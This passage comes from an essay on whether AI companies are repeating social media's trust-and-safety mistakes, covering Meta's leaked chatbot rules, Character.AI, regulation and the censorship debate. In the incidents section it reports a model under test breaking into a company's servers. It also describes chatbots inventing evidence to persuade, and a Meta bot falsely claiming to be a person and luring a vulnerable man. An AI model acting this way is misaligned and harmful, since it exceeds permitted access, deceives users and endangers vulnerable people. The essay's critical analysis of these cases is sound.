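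A Tech Policy Press article, not by Hunsberger, cites Europe's duty to explain while urging AI companies to learn from social media. But the Digital Services Act fits chatbots badly. It defines an online platform as a service that stores what users provide and spreads it to the public, whereas a chatbot writes a reply for one person. Anthropic accepts that some of its services fall within the Act, and its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers its detection systems, reports from users, and the blocking of web addresses by its search provider. A banned user can compare the ban fairly directly to an account suspension on a platform. The novelist would have to argue that a scene the chatbot never wrote was content she had provided, which seems implausible.

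AI companies could adopt the useful parts voluntarily. Giving users a specific reason and a human review makes as much sense for a banned chatbot account as for a banned dating profile. When a chatbot refuses a request, a reason and a way to report a mistake would usually be enough, because a full appeal for every scene it declines to write would take far more work than it was worth.

### Publishing incidents

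OpenAI has also disclosed a failure that did not involve a user appeal. In July, a model it was testing broke into a company's servers. The TrustCon 2026 episode listed in Masnick's *Trustcon stories* covered notices about the incident from OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

Publishing an incident lets outsiders see what kind of failure occurred and press for changes. Like a platform's transparency report, it informs the public but doesn't address individual users' cases, so the novelist couldn't learn from the July notices why a chatbot refused her scene.

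People who don't use the product may also need a response from the developer. If a model breaks into an organisation's servers, the organisation may not have an account with the developer, so it couldn't use an appeal form that requires a user ID. It needs the developer to contact it promptly, with enough detail to check what the model accessed.

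## Are AI companies repeating the platforms' mistakes, and does the comparison hold?

Hunsberger has criticised platform executives for treating trust and safety as a cost centre, a department that spends money without earning any, and the biggest platforms for giving very different communities much the same generic rules. She told All Tech Is Human that treating the work as a cost centre stops teams from adopting "thoughtful, long-term solutions", even as attackers use AI to do more harm.

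Both criticisms are about platforms, but she has warned about AI products too. On Ctrl-Alt-Speech in April 2024, she discussed an Anthropic experiment in which people read arguments written by its models and said how much each one had changed their minds. The most persuasive arguments came from models that were allowed to make up evidence. Hunsberger imagined someone inventing a fact and publishing it on several bogus news sites. Anyone who looked it up would then see an AI summary confirming it at the top of the search results, a prospect she said "super scares me".

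That warning concerned one product. Judging whether AI companies have picked up the platforms' habits requires knowing how they make decisions, which outsiders rarely see. Meta is an exception because its rules leaked.

### Meta's chatbot rules

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document that permitted its chatbots to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual", a line repeated in Claims Journal's *Ex-Google Safety Chief Warns AI Could Harm Children More Than Social Media* (2026). The document, titled "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages, according to *Meta backtracks on rules letting chatbots be creepy to kids*, and Meta confirmed it was authentic. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it, according to the marketing blog Winsome Marketing.

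Meta deleted the passages about romance with children but kept others that had alarmed Reuters. Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation, and 44 state attorneys general wrote to Meta and other technology companies, as Georgetown Law's *AI Companions & Harms to Children* recounts. Meta then stopped its chatbots from talking to teenagers about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or romance, and also blocked their access to characters such as "Step Mom". A Meta spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder's *Meta updates its AI chatbots to block conversations with teens* (2025).

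Meta is an odd example of an AI company that failed to learn from platforms, because it runs some of the largest ones. Earlier that summer it had removed many child predators from Facebook and Instagram, but it didn't hold its own chatbots to the same standard. An adult who talked to children on Instagram the way the document allowed the chatbots to would have risked a ban.

Lack of money doesn't explain this very well either. The company paid for 200 pages of rules and had several departments review them. The safety staff may have objected and been overruled, which would fit Hunsberger's account of a department with little standing, but the approvals are equally consistent with nobody objecting. The case is better evidence that a company can have a long policy and a formal sign-off and still approve something indefensible. Better rules might not have been enough. Winsome Marketing quotes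 notes, seen by the *Wall Street Journal*, in which employees described Meta's AI breaking its own rules within a few prompts.

### Character.AI

Character.AI is partly a platform. People talk to characters that they or other users created, but the company's model writes what the characters say. The Consumer Federation of America's *No license required* (2026) describes testers' conversations about mental health with five of the most-used "therapist" and "psychiatrist" characters. Platform moderators would recognise part of this problem, since a user had published a profile claiming a profession and the company had to decide whether to allow it.

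The service launched in September 2022 and was open to children from the age of 13, according to the campaign group ParentsTogether Action. A 14-year-old boy died by suicide after forming an intense relationship with one of its chatbots, and his mother sued the company. According to Forum AI, a federal judge treated the chatbot's output as a product and rejected the argument that the First Amendment protected it. The parties settled in early 2026, so higher courts have yet to decide whether a chatbot's words are speech.

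In October 2025, three years after its launch, Character.AI announced that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended chats. Qustodio, which sells parental controls, noted in *Is Character AI safe for kids?* that the terms of service still let 13-year-olds register. Character.AI was also working on "an under-18 experience", so the ban applied only to open-ended chats, not to the whole service.

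Character.AI presumably lost some users because of the restriction. A business loses more from a safety measure once it depends on what the measure restricts, so the company would probably have lost less by limiting these chats at launch.

### The company's own product

Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that generating troubling content is clearly different "morally, ethically, and technically" from letting users post it, although the law is unsettled. Ravi Iyer of the University of Southern California, who debated AI companions on Lawfare in October 2025, has long argued that the design of social media matters more than the moderation of individual posts. His argument is even stronger for chatbots, because the company designs the system that produces the content.

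In Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with Jeff Horwitz on Meta's Flawed Rules for AI Chatbots*, Horwitz, the Reuters reporter who obtained the rules, described how a Meta chatbot flirted with a man whose mind was impaired, told him it was real, suggested meeting and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way there and died of his injuries. The mistake was to build a chatbot that would claim to be a person. A moderator looking for banned words might have passed every message, since an invitation and an address are harmless between two people who know each other.

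But dating apps have a rule for this too. If a human user had invented an identity, courted a vulnerable man and invited him to a false address, a moderator would have removed the account as fake. Someone with platform experience would have identified the danger, even though banning an account doesn't help when the company itself runs the bot. Much of what Hunsberger describes as trust and safety is this kind of work, identifying dangers while a product is being designed. She complained, for example, that nobody had asked a scam specialist about X's rewritten links before the feature launched.

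Some of the platforms' best tools don't carry over to chatbots. Forum AI explains that platforms often detected misinformation by how fast and in what pattern people reshared it, and hardly looked at the words. Most chatbot conversations involve only one person, so there is no resharing to measure. AI companies can still look for suspicious behaviour across accounts, but they depend much more on reading what people write, which is worse for privacy.

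A former member of Meta's generative AI safety team makes a more ambitious objection in Forum AI's essay. The author argues that platforms spent fifteen years asking whether a post should stay up or come down, when they should have asked what they wanted people to see. A chatbot's developer has to ask what the chatbot should say. The author would therefore put most of the effort into training the model to exercise judgement, use the user's request mainly to understand the context, and keep checks on the finished answer as a last resort. A colleague, Robbie Goldfarb, proposes judging answers by whether qualified experts would find them reasonable, rather than whether they comply with a policy.

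Meta's document is good evidence for this. It set out what was permissible, and someone who asks only what a chatbot may say to a child can end up justifying a great deal. It's hard to see how anyone asked what a chatbot *should* say to a child could have suggested romantic conversation.

The essay is less fair to platforms. By its own account, they applied stricter standards to posts they recommended than to posts they only hosted, so they were already doing more than choosing what to keep or delete. Hunsberger's guidelines at Grindr covered how users should approach each other as well as what would get them banned. Expert judgement also doesn't remove the need for rules. Experts disagree about whether a chatbot should offer therapy at all, so the developer still has to choose, and a user who gets a refusal can't look up what a reasonable expert would have thought. (Forum AI also sells evaluations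 based on experts' standards.) The better lesson is that AI companies should write down what a good answer looks like, along with what is forbidden.

### The business case and state power

If Meta knew better and did it anyway, a lack of advice from platform veterans may not be AI companies' problem. Dean Jackson made a similar argument about platforms in the article *A Realist Perspective on Trust and Safety*, which Hunsberger and her fellow panellists discussed at TrustCon in July 2025. He thought the effort to make the internet safer through professional organisations and voluntary improvement had failed. Practitioners had tried to show that their work paid for itself, and companies had cut it anyway. In a passage that Masnick read out, Jackson concluded that, short of a mass consumer movement, perhaps only state power could move technology's leaders in a better direction.

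Hunsberger partly agreed. On the Ctrl-Alt-Speech recording, she said some regulation had been helpful because a safety team could point to it and say, "give me more resources. I have to do it." But she didn't trust governments to be sensible, especially about marginalised groups, and mentioned American efforts to shut down pornography for everyone, not only children. This is a practical worry for someone who ran safety at Grindr, because a government could also order a company to identify its users to the authorities.

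She also thought Jackson had dismissed the business case for safety too early. X had cut much of its safety staff and kept its users, but other companies had started to advertise safety as a reason to choose them, and she wanted more to do so. Masnick compared safety to customer support, which many companies treated as a cost to minimise in the 1980s and 1990s until some realised how much it shaped customers' opinion of them.

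The evidence since then is mixed at best. Roblox, one of Hunsberger's examples, has faced scrutiny over its moderation, according to The Star's *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job* (2025). Platformer's *Is anyone left to defend trust and safety?* described rolling layoffs at Meta, Google and Microsoft. One reader said in Platformer's follow-up, *Trust and safety workers on why they're not speaking out*, that the question at work was now often "What's the minimum we need to do" to avoid fines. Hunsberger complained in the same follow-up that Platformer's tone "seems unnecessarily adversarial".

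Regulation seems to create jobs, though perhaps not the ones Hunsberger wants. Anchor Change's *The State of Online Safety in Social Media* cites her figures, which suggest that one in five new trust and safety roles in 2025 would be in policy and compliance, many overseeing AI. Companies were hiring compliance professionals for many of these roles rather than people with long experience in trust and safety.

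Masnick's comparison with customer support also works less well for companion chatbots. Bad support annoys customers and may drive them away, but people who become dependent on a chatbot use it more, so in usage data they look like satisfied customers. This makes the business case for safety weakest for the users at greatest risk, at least until a company is sued.

Jackson's argument is stronger here. Meta changed its rules after a leak, and Character.AI restricted teenagers' chats after lawsuits and public pressure. But neither change required a new law. Much of the pressure came from journalists and courts, and Hunsberger's fear of giving governments more control over speech applies less to a lawsuit over a particular injury.

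Others who make the same comparison have reached conclusions closer to Jackson's. Tom Siegel, who founded Google's trust and safety team, told Reuters in September 2026 that AI companies were repeating social media's mistakes and might harm children more than social media had, and called for AI development to slow down. He said it was "unrealistic" to expect the industry to solve the problem without outside help. He had just become head of the Youth AI Safety Institute, which plans to test AI products against independent standards, much as laboratories crash-test cars. Anthropic and the OpenAI Foundation help fund the institute, so its independence will need watching. Hunsberger mostly wants safety teams inside companies to have more money and influence, whereas Siegel wants outsiders to measure the results.

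They would probably disagree about age checks as well. Siegel wants Anthropic and OpenAI to verify ages more strictly. On the TrustCon panel, Kazaryan warned that laws requiring age verification threaten anonymous speech, and Hunsberger recalled finding support online as a lonely teenager in the American South who was working out her sexuality. Her experience is a good reason not to shut teenagers out of the internet, but a weaker reason to give them companion chatbots, because the people who helped her were real and some of them presumably knew what she was going through.

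In the Tech Policy Press article discussed earlier, a former TikTok safety worker compares the outcry over AI companions with the "techlash" of 2018, when the public turned on social media companies. According to Tech Policy Press, the author worries mainly that AI is spreading so fast that developers would have to absorb decades of safety lessons in a few years. Hunsberger worries more about whether anyone will pay for safety work.

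### The censorship charge

David Sacks, who was President Trump's AI czar, rejects the comparison's central assumption that trust and safety is worth copying. In *This is Trust & Safety 2.0*, a September 2026 post on X, Sacks (2026) attacked a proposal to place outside safety evaluators within AI companies. He wrote that social media companies had created trust and safety teams "to censor conservative and dissident voices" during panics over Russia and Covid, and he predicted more subtle and comprehensive censorship. He called the evaluators "unfireable EA minders", after effective altruism, a movement with many supporters in AI safety. Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) makes the same case at length and names people who moved into AI safety from work on disinformation.

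People do move between the fields, and Hunsberger would like more of them to. But Sacks has the history wrong. Siegel worked at Google from 2004 and Hunsberger was moderating OkCupid in 2010, years before either panic. Hunsberger's work was mostly about harassment, scams and fake profiles. Masnick replied to the general charge in July 2026, after a federal court ruled against the State Department over its refusal to grant visas to people in the field. He argued that only governments, or people acting for them, can censor protected expression, and that nearly all trust and safety work has nothing to do with removing content.

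Masnick's first point is legally sound but won't reassure everyone. If a company quietly trained its chatbot to avoid one side of a political dispute, users would have a legitimate complaint however the law classified it. They might also never notice, so Sacks's worry about subtlety is reasonable. Published rules and outside monitoring of refusals would address that worry, but both would need people to do roughly the work he objects to. The evaluators he was attacking also aren't much like content moderators, since they mainly assess whether a model is dangerous.

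Sacks wants to hold AI companies accountable for harm through product liability instead of a system of government approval, according to *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026). The mother who sued Character.AI used product liability. This approach leaves speech rules to companies, but a court can usually act only after somebody has been hurt.

### Educating users

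Masnick and Kazaryan doubt that limits on chatbots can do much. Kazaryan said at TrustCon that "the responsibility shouldn't be in the tool, it should be on us". She argued that a tool will have problems however much a company limits it, because people have problems. She wanted schools to teach children from about age nine how to analyse information. Masnick feared that each new scandal pushes this slower work aside.

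Hunsberger agrees with much of this. In April 2024, after discussing labels and citations, she said the real solution was "teaching kids in schools". She had noticed that labels can backfire, because people who get used to warnings may trust whatever doesn't carry one. At TrustCon, she said that adults had blamed heavy metal and Dungeons & Dragons for corrupting teenagers when she was young, and that governments like to blame social problems on others. She suggested that proper mental health care and universal health insurance might make the technology less of a problem.

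She doesn't accept that education can replace guardrails, though, and told the same audience that "we really need those guardrails". The case of the man who set out for New York supports her view. Meta's products carried a disclaimer, and his family tried to keep him at home. His wife said he wasn't processing information correctly, so a lesson in critical thinking wouldn't have helped him any more than the disclaimer did.
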